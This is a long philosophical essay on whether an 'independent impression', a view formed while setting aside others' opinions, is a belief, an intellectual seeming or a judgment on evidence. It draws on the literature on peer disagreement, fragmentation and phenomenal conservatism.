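# The epistemic status of an independent impression: belief, seeming or evidence

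## What an independent impression is

An independent impression is the view a person reaches on a question while setting aside the mere fact of what other people think. The term developed in online discussions of how a group should pool its members' opinions, and philosophers who study disagreement have other names for nearly the same thing. An independent impression can differ from what the person ultimately believes. The people who coined the term mostly wanted a word to mark that difference, and they left open what kind of mental state an independent impression is.

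Zach Barnett (2024) gives an example in *Six Roles for Inclination*. A student works through a maths problem and gets 3, but the answer in the back of the book is 4. The student rechecks the working twice, still gets 3, and has no idea why the answer should be 4. Because such books are usually right, the student concludes that the working probably contains a mistake and that the answer is probably 4. But 3 still looks correct, in a way that Barnett calls "psychologically gripping". So the student believes the answer is 4 but also has something else that points to 3.

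The split can also fall between two numbers. Suppose a forecaster wants to know how likely some catastrophe is, and breaks the question into three steps. The forecaster puts the chance that the dangerous conditions arise at 0.8, the chance that the safeguards then fail at 0.7, and the chance that nobody contains the damage after that at 0.7. Multiplied together these come to 0.392, or about 40%. Three colleagues have studied the same question, and the forecaster trusts each of them exactly as much as the forecaster's own judgment. They have reached 5%, 5% and 10%. The forecaster finds no fault in the three estimates, but has no reason either to think that the other three people are the ones who slipped. So the forecaster averages the four figures and ends up 15% confident that the catastrophe will happen. (A plain average is the simplest way to count the colleagues and not always the right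 one. As Barnett points out, a full treatment would also look at how reliable each person is and how far their judgments depend on one another.)

If asked to go through the steps again, the forecaster would still give 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, which multiply to about 40%. Some people publicly give both their independent impression and the estimate they reach after taking other people's views into account, as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has done for the risk of an AI catastrophe.

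### The definition and its history

This report follows the definition in a 2021 post by Michael Aird on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. An independent impression is roughly what a person would believe about something without adjusting for what others believe and how trustworthy they seem. It can take into account other people's reasons for a belief, but not the mere fact that they hold it.

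If a colleague shows the forecaster records in which safeguards of this type failed in only two emergencies out of ten, the forecaster can cut the middle step from 0.7 to 0.2, and the impression drops to about 11%. If the colleague says only "I think it's 5%", the impression stays at 40%, and only the estimate that takes everyone's views into account should change. Someone else's opinion can still prompt rethinking that changes the impression. Barnett describes a logician who rechecks her work after seeing a teammate's different answer and finds a real mistake. Her impression has changed, because the teammate's answer caused the recheck but isn't part of her justification for the new result.

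The idea goes back to an April 2008 discussion on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human judgment. In *Conformity Questions*, Hal Finney wrote about Solomon Asch's experiments, in which a volunteer hears a whole group give the same wrong answer to an easy question. Finney took the unfashionable view that a person who hears eight others contradict the evidence of that person's own senses should go along with them, because in most such situations the eight have probably been right. A commenter, Rolf Nelson, replied that people lacked an accepted term for "the opinion of each person, before they factored in the opinions of the others", as quoted in the EA Forum's wiki entry *Independent impression*.

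Finney took up the point the same day in *Naming Beliefs* (2008), using the example of a crowd guessing the number of beans in a jar. If people call out their guesses in turn, the later guesses lean towards the earlier ones, and the group does worse than if everyone writes a number down in private. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, suggested calling the written-down kind of belief an "independent impression", and Anna Salamon and others seconded it. The other candidates included "first impression", "initial thought", "uncorrected impression" and "independent belief", and readers never quite settled on one.

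Some earlier writers drew the boundary differently from Aird. Salamon and Rayhawk (2009), in *The ethic of hand-washing and community epistemic practice*, credited the suggestion to Nelson but counted as impressions only those "based only on evidence we've ourselves verified". By that standard, the forecaster could not use the safeguard records without checking them. The economist Robin Hanson (2009), in a comment on their post, objected that evidence can be more or less indirect. Someone might have looked something up in an encyclopedia last week, or dimly remember doing so years ago, and Hanson asked, "is that my impression or my belief?"

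This is a good objection to the strict version. People learn nearly everything they know about distant or technical matters from others, so someone who set all of it aside would have almost no impressions left on any large question. Aird's version is more workable because it removes only opinions about the topic at issue. Some difficulty remains, because the forecaster's 0.7 for the safeguards might rest on an engineer's hunch, and the forecaster would then have to decide whether that hunch is an opinion on the topic or background.

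Two people revived the distinction in 2017. One was Katja Grace, who in *Impression track records* used "impression" for one's own sense of what seems true before taking other people's views into account, and "belief" for what one would actually bet on. In her example, her impression of a friend's new project is that it will never work, but several other friends who run similar projects are excited about it, so she believes it will probably succeed. Grace thought people might do better to keep track records of their impressions. A track record is meant to show how much weight a source deserves, and a record of someone's beliefs mixes skill at the question with skill at combining other people's answers.

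Gregory Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, arrived at the same distinction without having seen the earlier names for it, and called the two states "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered". He separated them because averaging views that already take account of other people's can give someone too much weight. In his example, Adam is 0.8 confident that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice, an equally good judge of trees, is 0.4 confident. Beatrice takes account of Adam's view and moves to 0.6. Charlie, who starts at 0.4, averages that with Adam's 0.8 and Beatrice's 0.6 and also reaches 0.6, whereas the average of the three original views is 0.53. Charlie has counted Adam's view about one and a half times, which would not have happened if Beatrice had reported her credence by her own lights, 0.4.

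One reader of Lewis's post warned against calling the impression an "inside view", which usually means reasoning from the details of a case. A forecaster who starts from how often similar disasters have happened is taking the outside view, but still isn't deferring to anyone. Another reader distinguished three things: the uncorrected output of a person's own model of the question, that output corrected for the model's uncertainty and the person's known biases, and the belief that also takes other people's opinions into account. Aird's wording fits the second best, because it excludes only other people's opinions. The forecaster in the example makes no such correction, so the 40% can stand for both of the first two.

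Among philosophers, Barnett uses the word "inclination" and lists several related terms. Alex Worsnip writes of a "personal take", Mattias Skipper and Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen of a "first-order judgment", and Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz of a "first-order attitude". Barnett claims only that these notions are close to one another. That caution seems right, because the words suggest different accounts of the state. For example, a person makes a judgment but may simply notice an inclination.

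### The vocabulary of disagreement

A *credence* is a degree of confidence in a proposition, from 0% to 100%. The forecaster's 15% is an *all-things-considered credence*, which reflects everything the forecaster knows. Barnett divides the evidence behind it into two kinds. *Core evidence* is the data and arguments that bear directly on the question, such as the maths problem itself or the records of past safeguards. *Testimonial evidence* comes from other people's opinions. The label is loose, because it also covers opinions that nobody testified to, such as an answer seen by peeking at a classmate's sheet.

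*Higher-order evidence* concerns how well somebody has handled the core evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives the example of Aisha, a pilot who works out from her gauges that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Then she notices that she is flying at an altitude where pilots, short of oxygen, get such calculations right only half the time, even though they feel perfectly clear-headed. Her altitude gives her good reason to doubt her arithmetic, though it has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank. Many philosophers think disagreement works the same way, at least when the other person is competent and has seen the same evidence.

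Setting aside other people's opinions, then, does not remove all higher-order evidence. Aisha could be flying alone, with no one's opinion to ignore, and still have reason to doubt her sum. In *Philosophy Without Belief* (2019), Barnett uses a broader notion, "insulated" reasoning, which leaves out certain higher-order worries, including disagreement.

A *peer* is someone as well informed and as reliable on the question as oneself. *Conciliationists* hold that a person who learns of a peer's disagreement must move substantially towards the peer's credence. In *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, the philosopher David Christensen (2026) imagines a student, Modini, who is 95% confident of one answer to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice. She learns that a little over 70% of decision theorists agree with her and over 20% favour the rival answer. Her confidence still falls to 75%, because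 so many able people disagree with her. Defenders of the *steadfast view* reply that one may sometimes keep one's credence despite a peer's disagreement, so a forecaster who had in fact reasoned well might be entitled to stay at or near 40%.

The two sides disagree about what the forecaster's final credence should be. Neither needs to deny that the forecaster has an impression of 40%. For a steadfast forecaster, the impression and the final credence may simply be the same. Christensen says modesty requires people with strong evidence of their own unreliability on a topic to be much less sure even of the claims that "seem right" to them when they consider the arguments for themselves. This implies that a claim can still seem right to someone who has become much less confident in it.

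### Three senses of "independent"

The word "independent" causes trouble, because writers on disagreement use it for three different things, and an impression need have only one of them.

In the forum discussions, "independent" means *free of testimony*. The 40% is independent in this sense because it isn't based on the colleagues' opinions.

Christensen's independence principle requires an assessment that is *free of the reasoning in dispute*. When the forecaster asks whether the colleagues are likely to have got the question right, the answer must not rely on the three-step calculation that the colleagues' figures put in doubt. Otherwise the forecaster could argue that the true figure is 40%, that the colleagues said 5%, and that they must therefore be poor judges. Aisha could likewise argue that she must be immune to thin air because her sum came out right. In this sense the 40% is not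 independent, since it consists entirely of the disputed reasoning. Finding an impression involves keeping one's own reasoning and dropping other people's opinions, whereas the principle requires dropping one's own reasoning when judging who is more reliable.

Another sense is *statistical independence*. Two people's answers are independent in this sense when learning that one is right does not change the chance that the other is. Averaging a crowd's guesses about the number of beans in a jar relies on something close to this, because errors cancel only if people err in different directions. Ignoring one another's opinions often helps, but Barnett makes clear that it does not guarantee statistical independence. If a weaker logician fails on all the advanced problems that defeat her stronger teammate, her answers are no check on the teammate's, even if she reached them privately. Similarly,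 two of the forecaster's colleagues might never have spoken to each other but have learned the subject from the same textbook, which contained a bad table. Their two figures of 5% would be free of testimony but worth little more than a single figure.

### What an account of the state has to explain

People who agree on when to speak of an impression define it differently. For Grace it is a sense of what seems true. For Finney it is a belief one *would have had*, which suggests that one need not hold it now. Lewis treats it as a second credence. Philosophers offer four main candidates. An impression might be a belief, or it might be an intellectual *seeming*, a state in which something appears true, which can persist when one does not believe it. It might be a judgment on part of one's evidence, which is Barnett's view. Or it might be best treated as a reading, like a thermometer's, that the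 person who has it weighs along with other people's readings.

Any candidate should explain how an impression feels and why it persists. The student has every reason to think that 3 is wrong and accepts that it is, but 3 still looks right. For this reason, one reader of Lewis's post suggested the word "seemings" and compared the case to an optical illusion, which looks the same even to someone who knows it is an illusion.

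It is harder to see how an illusion could produce a figure of 40%. The forecaster got that number by multiplying the values assigned to several steps, not from how likely the catastrophe seemed. Changing one of those values by 0.1 would have changed the result. An account that suits the student's 3 may not explain where such a figure comes from or what it measures.

Suppose the forecaster had forgotten the third step and arrived at 56%. It seems natural to count this mistake against the forecaster's reasoning, even if the final credence, after averaging, turned out to be sensible. But nobody is irrational for seeing a straight stick look bent in water. Whether a person can be irrational in having an impression is therefore a fair test between the candidates, and Barnett thinks the answer is yes.

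Finally, an account should explain why anyone would keep an independent impression, given that the forecaster considers the 15% a better guide to the truth than the 40%. Finney, Grace and Lewis all answer that other people can use it. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who tries to reach conclusions in macroeconomics without relying on the consensus model, hoping to nudge the profession towards the truth. Yet Sumner says that an economist made dictator should still carry out the consensus policy. He grants that this is hard for people to accept, since it implies "two levels of belief about what is true".

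Sumner's phrase describes both levels as beliefs. So does the EA Forum's entry, which defines an independent impression as "a belief formed through a process that excludes epistemic deference". Taken at face value, this would mean the student believes both that the answer is 3 and that it is 4.

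## Whether it is a belief

Sumner's talk of two levels of belief would be harmless if "belief" meant any state in which a person leans towards an answer, but philosophers usually require more. In 1949 Gilbert Ryle described someone who believes that the ice on a pond is dangerously thin. This person will readily say so and argue with anyone who denies it, but will also skate with care, imagine what might go wrong and warn the other skaters. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, builds on Ryle and treats a belief as a cluster of dispositions covering what a person does and feels as well as what they say.

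Four features of belief matter most to whether an independent impression counts as one. People use their beliefs to decide what to do, including what to bet on. They combine their beliefs to reach new conclusions, and they are normally prepared to assert them. They are also supposed to revise their beliefs when any relevant evidence comes in, whatever its source.

### How the 40% measures up

Suppose somebody offers to sell the forecaster a ticket for 30 cents that is sure to pay one dollar if the catastrophe happens. This would be a bargain for someone who is 40% confident that it will happen, since the ticket would be worth 40 cents to them. The forecaster turns it down because, at 15% confidence, it is worth only 15 cents. The forecaster also relies on the 15% figure in bigger decisions, such as how much to spend on insurance.

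Impressions can still affect what people do. Barnett imagines 50 doctors who treat an illness and do research on it. Patients can safely take only one of two drugs, X or Y. When the doctors look at the data, 45 think X works better, while Holly and four others think Y does. In past disputes like this, the larger group has been right nine times out of ten, so Holly should give her patients X. But she may do well to study Y, because a profession learns faster if a few people pursue the less popular option, and doctors may do their best research on the drug that looks better to them.

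*Six Roles for Inclination* describes a similar case. Five people on a logic team vote on a problem with two possible answers, and the team submits the majority answer. Violet is right 90% of the time, the other four are each right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If everyone copies Violet, the team is right 90% of the time. If everyone votes for their own answer, it is right about 93% of the time. So if Ash, one of the other four, peeks at Violet's sheet and sees a different answer, Ash can have a good reason to vote for her own answer while thinking it is probably wrong.

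These cases don't make the impression a belief. Holly studies Y because she thinks her profession will learn more if somebody does, although she thinks X is probably the better drug. Ash votes as she does because of what she believes about how teams win. If either of them had to bet on the question itself, she should bet against her own impression.

The forecaster doesn't use the 40% to form other beliefs either. Suppose the forecaster thinks that if the catastrophe happened, there would be a 50% chance of the government falling. The forecaster should then put the probability of both happening at 7.5%, which is half of 15%. The answer would be 20% only if someone had asked for a calculation that ignored the colleagues' views throughout. The forecaster can draw conclusions from the 40%, but these are further impressions and don't become part of what the forecaster believes. Similarly, the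 forecaster can assert the 40%, but would mislead people without adding a phrase like "by my own reasoning".

The clearest mismatch between an impression and a belief is over evidence. Goldberg (2012), in *Defending Philosophy in the Face of Systematic Disagreement*, starts from some truisms about belief. It is inappropriate to believe something if you think that the balance of evidence is against it, or even if you merely ought to think that the evidence doesn't strongly support it. The student who keeps getting 3 thinks that the evidence as a whole, including the answer key, favours 4. If getting 3 amounted to believing that the answer is 3, the student would be breaking a basic rule of rationality and ought to stop. But the student has already taken full account of the answer key by concluding that the answer is probably 4. There may well be a mistake in the working, but the fault would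 be in the arithmetic, not in how the student treated the answer key.

An impression and a belief can still coincide. Someone who has heard no other opinions may have the same figure for both, and so may someone who follows the steadfast view, which Thomas Kelly defended early on. The problem for the belief account is that some people revise their belief after hearing other opinions while their impression stays the same.

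### Two credences at once

A defender of the belief account might answer that the forecaster has two credences about the catastrophe, 40% and 15%. Gregory Lewis's phrase "credence by my lights" suggests something like this. There is a standard argument against this view.

A credence is supposed to fix the price someone would regard as fair for a bet. A forecaster with a credence of 40% in the catastrophe should be willing to pay 40 cents for a ticket that pays one dollar if it happens. If the forecaster also has a credence of 15% in the same proposition, they should be willing to sell an identical ticket for 15 cents. A bookmaker could then sell the forecaster a ticket for 40 cents and buy one back for 15. The forecaster loses 25 cents either way, because the payouts cancel if the catastrophe happens and neither ticket pays if it doesn't. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a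 loss a Dutch book.

The guaranteed loss shows that having both credences would be irrational. It doesn't show that having both is impossible, since people often have inconsistent beliefs and lose money through them. But the irrationality alone is awkward for the belief account, because the forecaster seems to have done nothing irrational. They worked through the problem, listened to three people who were equally likely to be right, and adjusted.

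There is also a simpler point, which I think is the stronger one.

The bookmaker's plan would fail at once, because the forecaster wouldn't pay 40 cents for the ticket. A dislike of gambling or a suspicion that the bookmaker knows something can't explain the refusal, because the forecaster would happily buy the same ticket for 10 cents. The forecaster's only betting price is 15 cents.

### Beliefs in separate compartments

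Some philosophers think that a single mind can contain several sets of beliefs, each active in different settings. If so, the 40% might belong to one set and the 15% to another, and the bookmaker would never find both active at once.

The best-known example comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, points out that Lewis did not act like someone who believed Princeton had an impossible geometry. In Egan's version, Lewis pointed north sensibly enough both on the street and on the train, but the two directions didn't fit together. Frank Ramsey had called belief a map by which we steer. Egan, following a suggestion by Seth Yalcin, prefers to think of an atlas. Lewis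 had two maps, each consistent, and used them in different places.

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, turn this into a model. In their example, Jack can't say who lives in apartment 23-H, but if someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he answers at once that she is the person in 23-H. They describe Jack with a table in which each row gives a situation where he has to choose or answer, and the information he can access there. In the fuller version, each row has its own credence function, and a rational person acts on the row for their current situation. Such a table would be easy to write for the forecaster, with 40% in the row for "asked to go through the steps" and 15% in the row for "offered a bet".

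The table would fit what the forecaster says and does, but the cases that motivate fragmentation all involve people who fail to use information they have when they need it. Egan describes someone whose television goes dark in a power cut, and who goes upstairs to check email on a computer that needs the same electricity. When the computer doesn't start, this person realizes the mistake and gives up the plan. The forecaster, by contrast, used the 40% to work out the 15%, and can consider the two numbers together without revising either.

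A fragmentationist could reply that two fragments can operate at the same time. Egan adapts a case from Robert Stalnaker about Ron, who plays excellent chess while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their games. One set of beliefs seems to guide his moves while another guides his advice. Perhaps the 40% likewise guides what the forecaster says about the steps while the 15% guides the betting. But the cases differ, because Ron means his advice and expects it to help, whereas the forecaster doesn't offer the 40% as the best available figure and would warn anyone who took it that way.

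One could still insist on a separate compartment that becomes active only when someone asks the forecaster to leave the colleagues out. But Elga and Rayo themselves warn that if the situations in the table are too specific, the table just lists the person's dispositions and no longer explains them. A compartment whose only effect is to produce the answer "40%" when someone asks for the impression has this problem. Norby goes further in *Against fragmentation* and argues that talk of fragments, as philosophers commonly use it, doesn't pick out anything psychological. The argument here doesn't need that claim, because the forecaster's case is different even if Lewis and Jack have fragmented beliefs.

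Lai's more recent defence of fragmentation, *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox* (2025), helps to show why. Lai discusses Anna, a historian who believes every claim in her book but writes in the preface that at least one of them is false. Lai argues that Anna's beliefs are not a unified whole, so the demand that they all be consistent doesn't apply to her. Lai also mentions that some philosophers would treat several other distinctions as kinds of fragmentation, such as that between believing a theory and merely endorsing it. The distinction between impressions and beliefs would be a natural addition.

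But Lai's defence of Anna depends on the limits of human memory. Lai thinks it would be absurd for Anna to add the preface if her book contained only two claims and she had both of them, and the reasons for them, vividly in mind. The forecaster is much closer to that case, with three steps to multiply and four numbers to average, and can keep all of them in view. If the 40% were a belief, the forecaster ought to give it up under those conditions, but the forecaster keeps it.

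### Partly believing

Schwitzgebel's example of a different sort of division is Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely judges that all races are equally intelligent. Yet she feels more surprise when a black student says something insightful than when a white student does, and her grading is biased in the same direction. Schwitzgebel thinks she is somewhere between believing that the races are equally intelligent and not believing it, because she has some of the dispositions that make up the belief and lacks others. Similarly, a computer that crashes only after print jobs is neither simply stable nor simply unstable.

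Other philosophers want a definite answer about people like Juliet. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler take belief to follow what a person endorses on reflection, so on their view Juliet believes in equality. David Hunter gives more weight to how people act and react from day to day, and on his approach she has a racist belief that she rejects. On either view, the forecaster doesn't believe the 40%, because the forecaster endorses 15% on reflection and acts on it from day to day.

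Schwitzgebel's objection to a proposal by Darrell Rowbottom supports the same point. Rowbottom suggests that people like Juliet shift between beliefs as their circumstances change. Schwitzgebel asks what Juliet believes while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race. Rowbottom's view provides no good answer, although people surely keep their general beliefs while they mow lawns. It is easy to say what the forecaster believes while mowing the lawn. The forecaster is 15% confident that the catastrophe will happen, and would need to stop and think about the steps to reach a different figure.

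A different forecaster might be a real case of in-between belief. This person sincerely says "15%" but lies awake at night, fills the cellar with tinned food and can't bear to sell the one-dollar ticket for less than 40 cents. The colleagues' figures have changed this person's judgment but little else. This certainly happens, and it may be common with frightening subjects. But it is a problem that can arise after someone changes their mind, and a person can have an impression without it.

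Even the calm forecaster has a little of what goes with believing the 40%, because the forecaster can argue for the figure and can't see what is wrong with the argument. Saying that the forecaster believes the 40% to a very small extent wouldn't explain much, though Schwitzgebel's account leaves room for it by allowing a continuum between having all the relevant dispositions and having none. The student who gets 3 would far more naturally say "I keep getting 3" than "I believe it's 3, but it's 4".

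### Weaker senses of "believe"

Perhaps this standard for belief is too high. On the Lockean account, to believe something is just to have a credence above some threshold, say 0.75. Barnett imagines someone who often works on tricky maths problems and knows that they get 74% of them right. Their answers fall just short of belief, even though each one seems right and is the product of their own thinking. It would be odd to attach much importance to a difference of one percentage point.

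Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre (2016) argue in *Belief is weak* that ordinary belief requires much less than this. On their view, you can believe something just by thinking it likely, even if you aren't entitled to assert it. Part of their argument is that "I don't believe it will rain" usually means that the speaker believes it *won't* rain, while words for stronger states don't work this way. For example, "I'm not certain it will rain" doesn't mean that the speaker is certain it won't. Roger Clarke replies in *Strong Belief is Ordinary* that English has several other expressions for attributing belief, and that these fail the tests that "believe" and "think" seem to pass. So even if those two verbs express something weak, it doesn't follow that the everyday concept of belief is weak.

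The question about impressions doesn't depend on who is right. Even if belief is as weak as Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre think, the student believes that the answer is 4, because the student thinks that 4 is likely and 3 is not. The forecaster doesn't think the catastrophe is likely on either figure. Some versions of the view make belief weaker still. *A Puzzle About Weak Belief*, which argues that the view has trouble with beliefs in conditionals, describes it as allowing rational belief with low credence. That could cover a best guess among many options, such as the horse most likely to win a ten-horse race, but the student's best guess is still 4. A weak belief needs less support than a strong one, but unlike an impression, it depends on everything the person knows.

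Goldberg's own proposal has a more interesting version of the same problem. He wants to make sense of philosophy, where disagreements are often what he calls systematic: they extend to many related questions, each side has a substantial following, and they persist even though both sides keep responding to the arguments. He thinks it is unreasonable to believe a philosophical claim under these conditions. Yet philosophers keep defending their claims, and he doesn't want to conclude that they are all unreasonable or insincere.

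Goldberg's solution is an attitude he calls *attitudinal speculation*. Someone who speculates that p, in this sense, regards p as more likely than not but thinks the total evidence doesn't justify believing it. Goldberg is sympathetic to treating this as a credence above 0.5 and below whatever belief requires. He recognises that philosophers are more attached to their views than to ordinary speculations, and puts this down to things like professional rewards and the importance of the subject. An advantage of the proposal is that it makes some disagreements look reasonable. If one philosopher has a credence of 0.55 and another of 0.45, they are on opposite sides, but it may be very hard to tell from the evidence which of them is right.

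One of Barnett's two objections concerns disputes with more than two sides. Suppose there are only three views in ethics: consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. If someone gives deontology a credence of 0.4 and each of the others 0.3, it makes sense to call them a deontologist. But 0.4 is below 0.5, so on Goldberg's definition they don't even speculate that deontology is true. Barnett suggests changing the definition so that people speculate that p if they think p is the most likely of the options. But then whether they speculate that p depends on how they divide up the options. If the only options are deontology and everything else, the same person speculates that deontology is false, because everything else has a combined credence of 0.6.

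His other objection is more serious, and the repair doesn't help with it. In the example, Pat is a physicalist. She thinks, roughly, that everything, including the mind, is physical. She finds the arguments for physicalism persuasive and the objections weak, and at first most philosophers in the field agree with her. Then dualism, the view that the mind is something over and above the physical, becomes dominant. Pat studies the new arguments and isn't impressed, and the old objections to physicalism seem as bad to her as ever. But she respects the other philosophers, so her credence in physicalism falls, perhaps below 0.5, and she would now be wiser to bet on dualism.

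On Goldberg's account, Pat should stop being a physicalist at that point, and may even have to become a dualist, because of what other people think. Barnett, who calls the case "Turning Tide", finds this strange. The arguments look no different to Pat than they did before. She can still defend physicalism with conviction, and to defend dualism she would have to use arguments that she thinks are bad.

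Goldberg anticipated something like this. In a footnote, he says he isn't sure that a philosopher has to think their view is the better supported one. Someone might defend a "long shot" and accept the duty to give reasons and answer objections. But he finds it "slightly perverse" to do this without expecting the view to prevail in the end. Barnett also sees some force in this worry, and answers it with the example of the logic team. Ash votes for an answer she thinks is probably wrong, which isn't perverse because the team does better when people vote that way.

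Whether to call Pat a physicalist after opinion has turned against physicalism is a dispute about a label. Either way, physicalism still looks right to her when she considers the arguments, and she still thinks it is probably false. Her position is the same as the student's, and it isn't speculation. Nor is she merely accepting or endorsing physicalism for the sake of inquiry, which a person can do without believing it. People can decide what to endorse, but Pat didn't decide to find the arguments for dualism weak, any more than the student decided to get 3.

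### Beliefs about the evidence

The belief considered so far is about the catastrophe, or about the answer to the maths problem. An independent impression might instead be a belief about what the core evidence supports. The forecaster may believe that the chance of the catastrophe is 15%, and also that the core evidence, taken alone, supports 40%. These beliefs are about different things, so they don't contradict each other, and a bookmaker couldn't exploit them to guarantee a profit.

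Barnett's *Six Roles for Inclination* shows why the impression can't be a belief about what the core evidence supports. Barnett's example is Ash, but the student's case also shows this. The student can reason that this is a maths problem, so the problem itself determines which answer is right. The book gives 4 as the answer, and the book is usually reliable, so the problem itself probably supports 4. The student now believes that the core evidence supports 4, but is still getting 3. If the impression were a belief about what the core evidence supports, it would be 4.

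The forecaster ends up in the same position as the person with the maths problem, even though a maths problem determines its answer and the records of past emergencies don't determine whether there will be a catastrophe. If the three colleagues worked from the same records and arguments, their figures are some indication of what those records and arguments support. If three people who are just as good at reading the evidence think it supports a much lower figure, the forecaster has little reason to go on believing that it supports 40%.

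The proposal does better when the colleagues have seen something that the forecaster hasn't. Suppose they have all read a confidential report on the safeguards. Their low figures might then reflect the report, and the forecaster could consistently believe both that the publicly available evidence supports 40% and that the true chance is much lower. Here the impression and the belief about the evidence agree, which may be why the proposal is so tempting. But they agree only because the colleagues' figures are no longer a reason to doubt how the forecaster handled the evidence. When the figures are a reason for doubt, the belief about the evidence changes but the impression doesn't.

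### Beliefs one would have had

By contrast, under the most familiar definitions, Finney's and Aird's, the forecaster doesn't now believe the 40% but would if the colleagues' opinions weren't available.

An impression can't be defined as whatever the person believed before hearing from anyone else, because some people hear the opinions first. If Ash looks at Violet's answer before trying the problem, she starts out confident that Violet is right. She may then work through the problem and get the opposite answer. She never believed that her own answer was correct, but it is still the answer she got.

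The account based on what someone *would* believe handles this case, since without Violet's answer Ash would presumably have believed her own. But in Barnett's variation, Ash always looks at her teammates' answers unless she is alone, and being alone makes her too anxious to solve anything. Today her teammates are present, and she has peeked at Violet's sheet and worked out an answer of her own. If the problem were her only evidence, she would be alone, so she would panic and come up with nothing. On this account she therefore has no impression, and a team rule to vote for the answer she would have reached would have her leave the sheet blank, even though she has worked one out.

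The forecaster could have the same problem if they can't think clearly at home and can concentrate only in an office where people constantly talk about their own estimates. If they arrive at 40% there while ignoring the talk, we can't tell what they would have thought without it.

Taking evidence away changes a person's circumstances, and that change can have effects unrelated to the evidence. Barnett makes a parallel point about adding evidence, with an example from Sophie Horowitz. Ivan becomes severely irrational whenever he believes there are spiders nearby, but he can *suppose* there are spiders nearby and reason well about it. His thoughts on that supposition are quite different from what he would think if he found some.

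The obvious repair, ruling out panic and other failures of reason, does not work. An impression would then be what a person would believe if they had only the core evidence and reasoned from it perfectly. This excludes Ash's anxiety, but also her mistakes, because a perfect reasoner would believe whatever the core evidence supports. To find out what her impression is, Ash would have to ask what that evidence supports, and since Violet's answer is a good guide to that, she would end up with Violet's answer again. The repaired account is therefore the view that an impression is a belief about what the core evidence supports, and it fails for the same reason.

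The repair also makes mistaken impressions impossible. A forecaster who forgets the third step and gets 56% has a mistaken impression, but on the repaired account they would have a flawless one without knowing what it was.

A more modest repair might exclude only unusual disturbances, such as panic, and leave a person's ordinary weaknesses in place. Ash would keep her habit of dropping negation signs but lose her fear of empty rooms. This is closer to what people mean when they ask for someone's own view, and it would give the right answer for most people on most days. But it is hard to say which weaknesses count as disturbances. Ash's anxiety might be as much a part of her as her carelessness with signs. It seems irrelevant because she isn't anxious now and already has an answer. The modest repair works only when the imaginary Ash gets the same answer as the real one, and we can check this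 by looking at what the real Ash has written down.

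## Whether it is an intellectual seeming

Ash wrote down her answer because it looked right to her, and it still does. If her impression is a seeming, which philosophers also call an *appearance*, she can have it without believing that the answer is right.

### Huemer's principle

Michael Huemer's theory of justified belief, *phenomenal conservatism*, is based on seemings. Its single principle is that if it seems to someone that p, then, provided there are no defeaters, that person "thereby has at least some degree of justification for believing that p" (Huemer 2007, *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism*).

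Huemer's *Phenomenal Conservatism*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes several kinds of seeming. It can look to someone as if there is a squirrel outside the window, which is a perceptual seeming. Someone can also seem to remember eating a tomatillo cake, or seem to notice a slight thirst. An intellectual seeming, or intuition, comes from thinking about a claim and not from the senses. For example, someone who wonders whether an object could be completely blue and also red may find it obvious that it couldn't. If the student's 3 is a seeming, it is an intellectual one.

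A defeater is information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. If a stick looks bent in water but feels straight, its feel is a *rebutting* defeater, because it is evidence that the stick isn't bent. If a wall looks red and someone then learns that a red light is shining on it, the information about the light is an *undercutting* defeater. The wall may still be red, but its look is no longer a good guide to its colour.

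Huemer added the words "at least some degree" to his original principle because a "weak and wavering appearance" shouldn't be enough to justify a belief fully. "Thereby" means that the seeming itself provides the justification, so people don't first have to establish that their seemings are usually accurate.

His main argument is that anyone who rejects the principle undermines their own position. Apart from cases like wishful thinking, people believe something because it seems true to them or because it follows from other things that seem true. But a belief is justified only if the person holds it because of something that supports it. Someone who knows the scientific case for evolution, but accepts the theory only because a tarot reader said it was true, isn't justified in believing it. So if seemings never justified anything, ordinary beliefs would all be unjustified, including the belief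 that seemings don't justify anything.

Laurence BonJour answers that only some seemings need to count. Earl Conee goes further. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Seemings and Justification*, he thinks that things often seem true to people because they have evidence for them, and that this evidence justifies their beliefs. On this view, the records and arguments behind the forecaster's three steps may support 40%, but the fact that 40% seems right does not. Conee could still agree that the forecaster's impression is a seeming, since what an impression is doesn't depend on how much support it gives or on Huemer's principle.

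### A distinct state or an inclination to believe

Huemer and George Bealer think that seemings are a distinct kind of mental state. Others think that a seeming is just an inclination to believe something. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux (2009) defend this view of philosophical intuitions in *If Intuitions Must Be Evidential then Philosophy is in Big Trouble*.

One of Huemer's objections uses a principle from early set theory, that for any condition there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. This seems obviously true, but Bertrand Russell showed that it leads to a contradiction, because the set of all sets that aren't members of themselves would be a member of itself if and only if it wasn't. The principle still seems true to people who know the proof, and Huemer thinks someone could be so sure a seeming was false that they had no inclination to believe it.

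Earlenbaugh and Molyneux reply that a person can have competing inclinations. A dieter can be inclined both to eat a cake and to leave it, and will act on the stronger inclination. In the same way, people who know Russell's proof are still inclined to accept the principle, but they are much more strongly inclined to reject it, so they do. This reply is reasonable, and it would also work for the student, who could be inclined to believe 3 and more strongly inclined to believe 4.

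Bealer has a different objection. While he is writing, he is inclined to believe countless things about numbers, but he isn't having any intuitions about them, because his "mind is full". On his view, an intuition happens at a particular time. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux answer that it can be true that the philosopher Edmund Gettier has a certain intuition even when he is asleep. They say that people notice their intuitions only when these are active, and that concluding that intuitions are always active is like thinking a fridge light is always on because it is on whenever we look.

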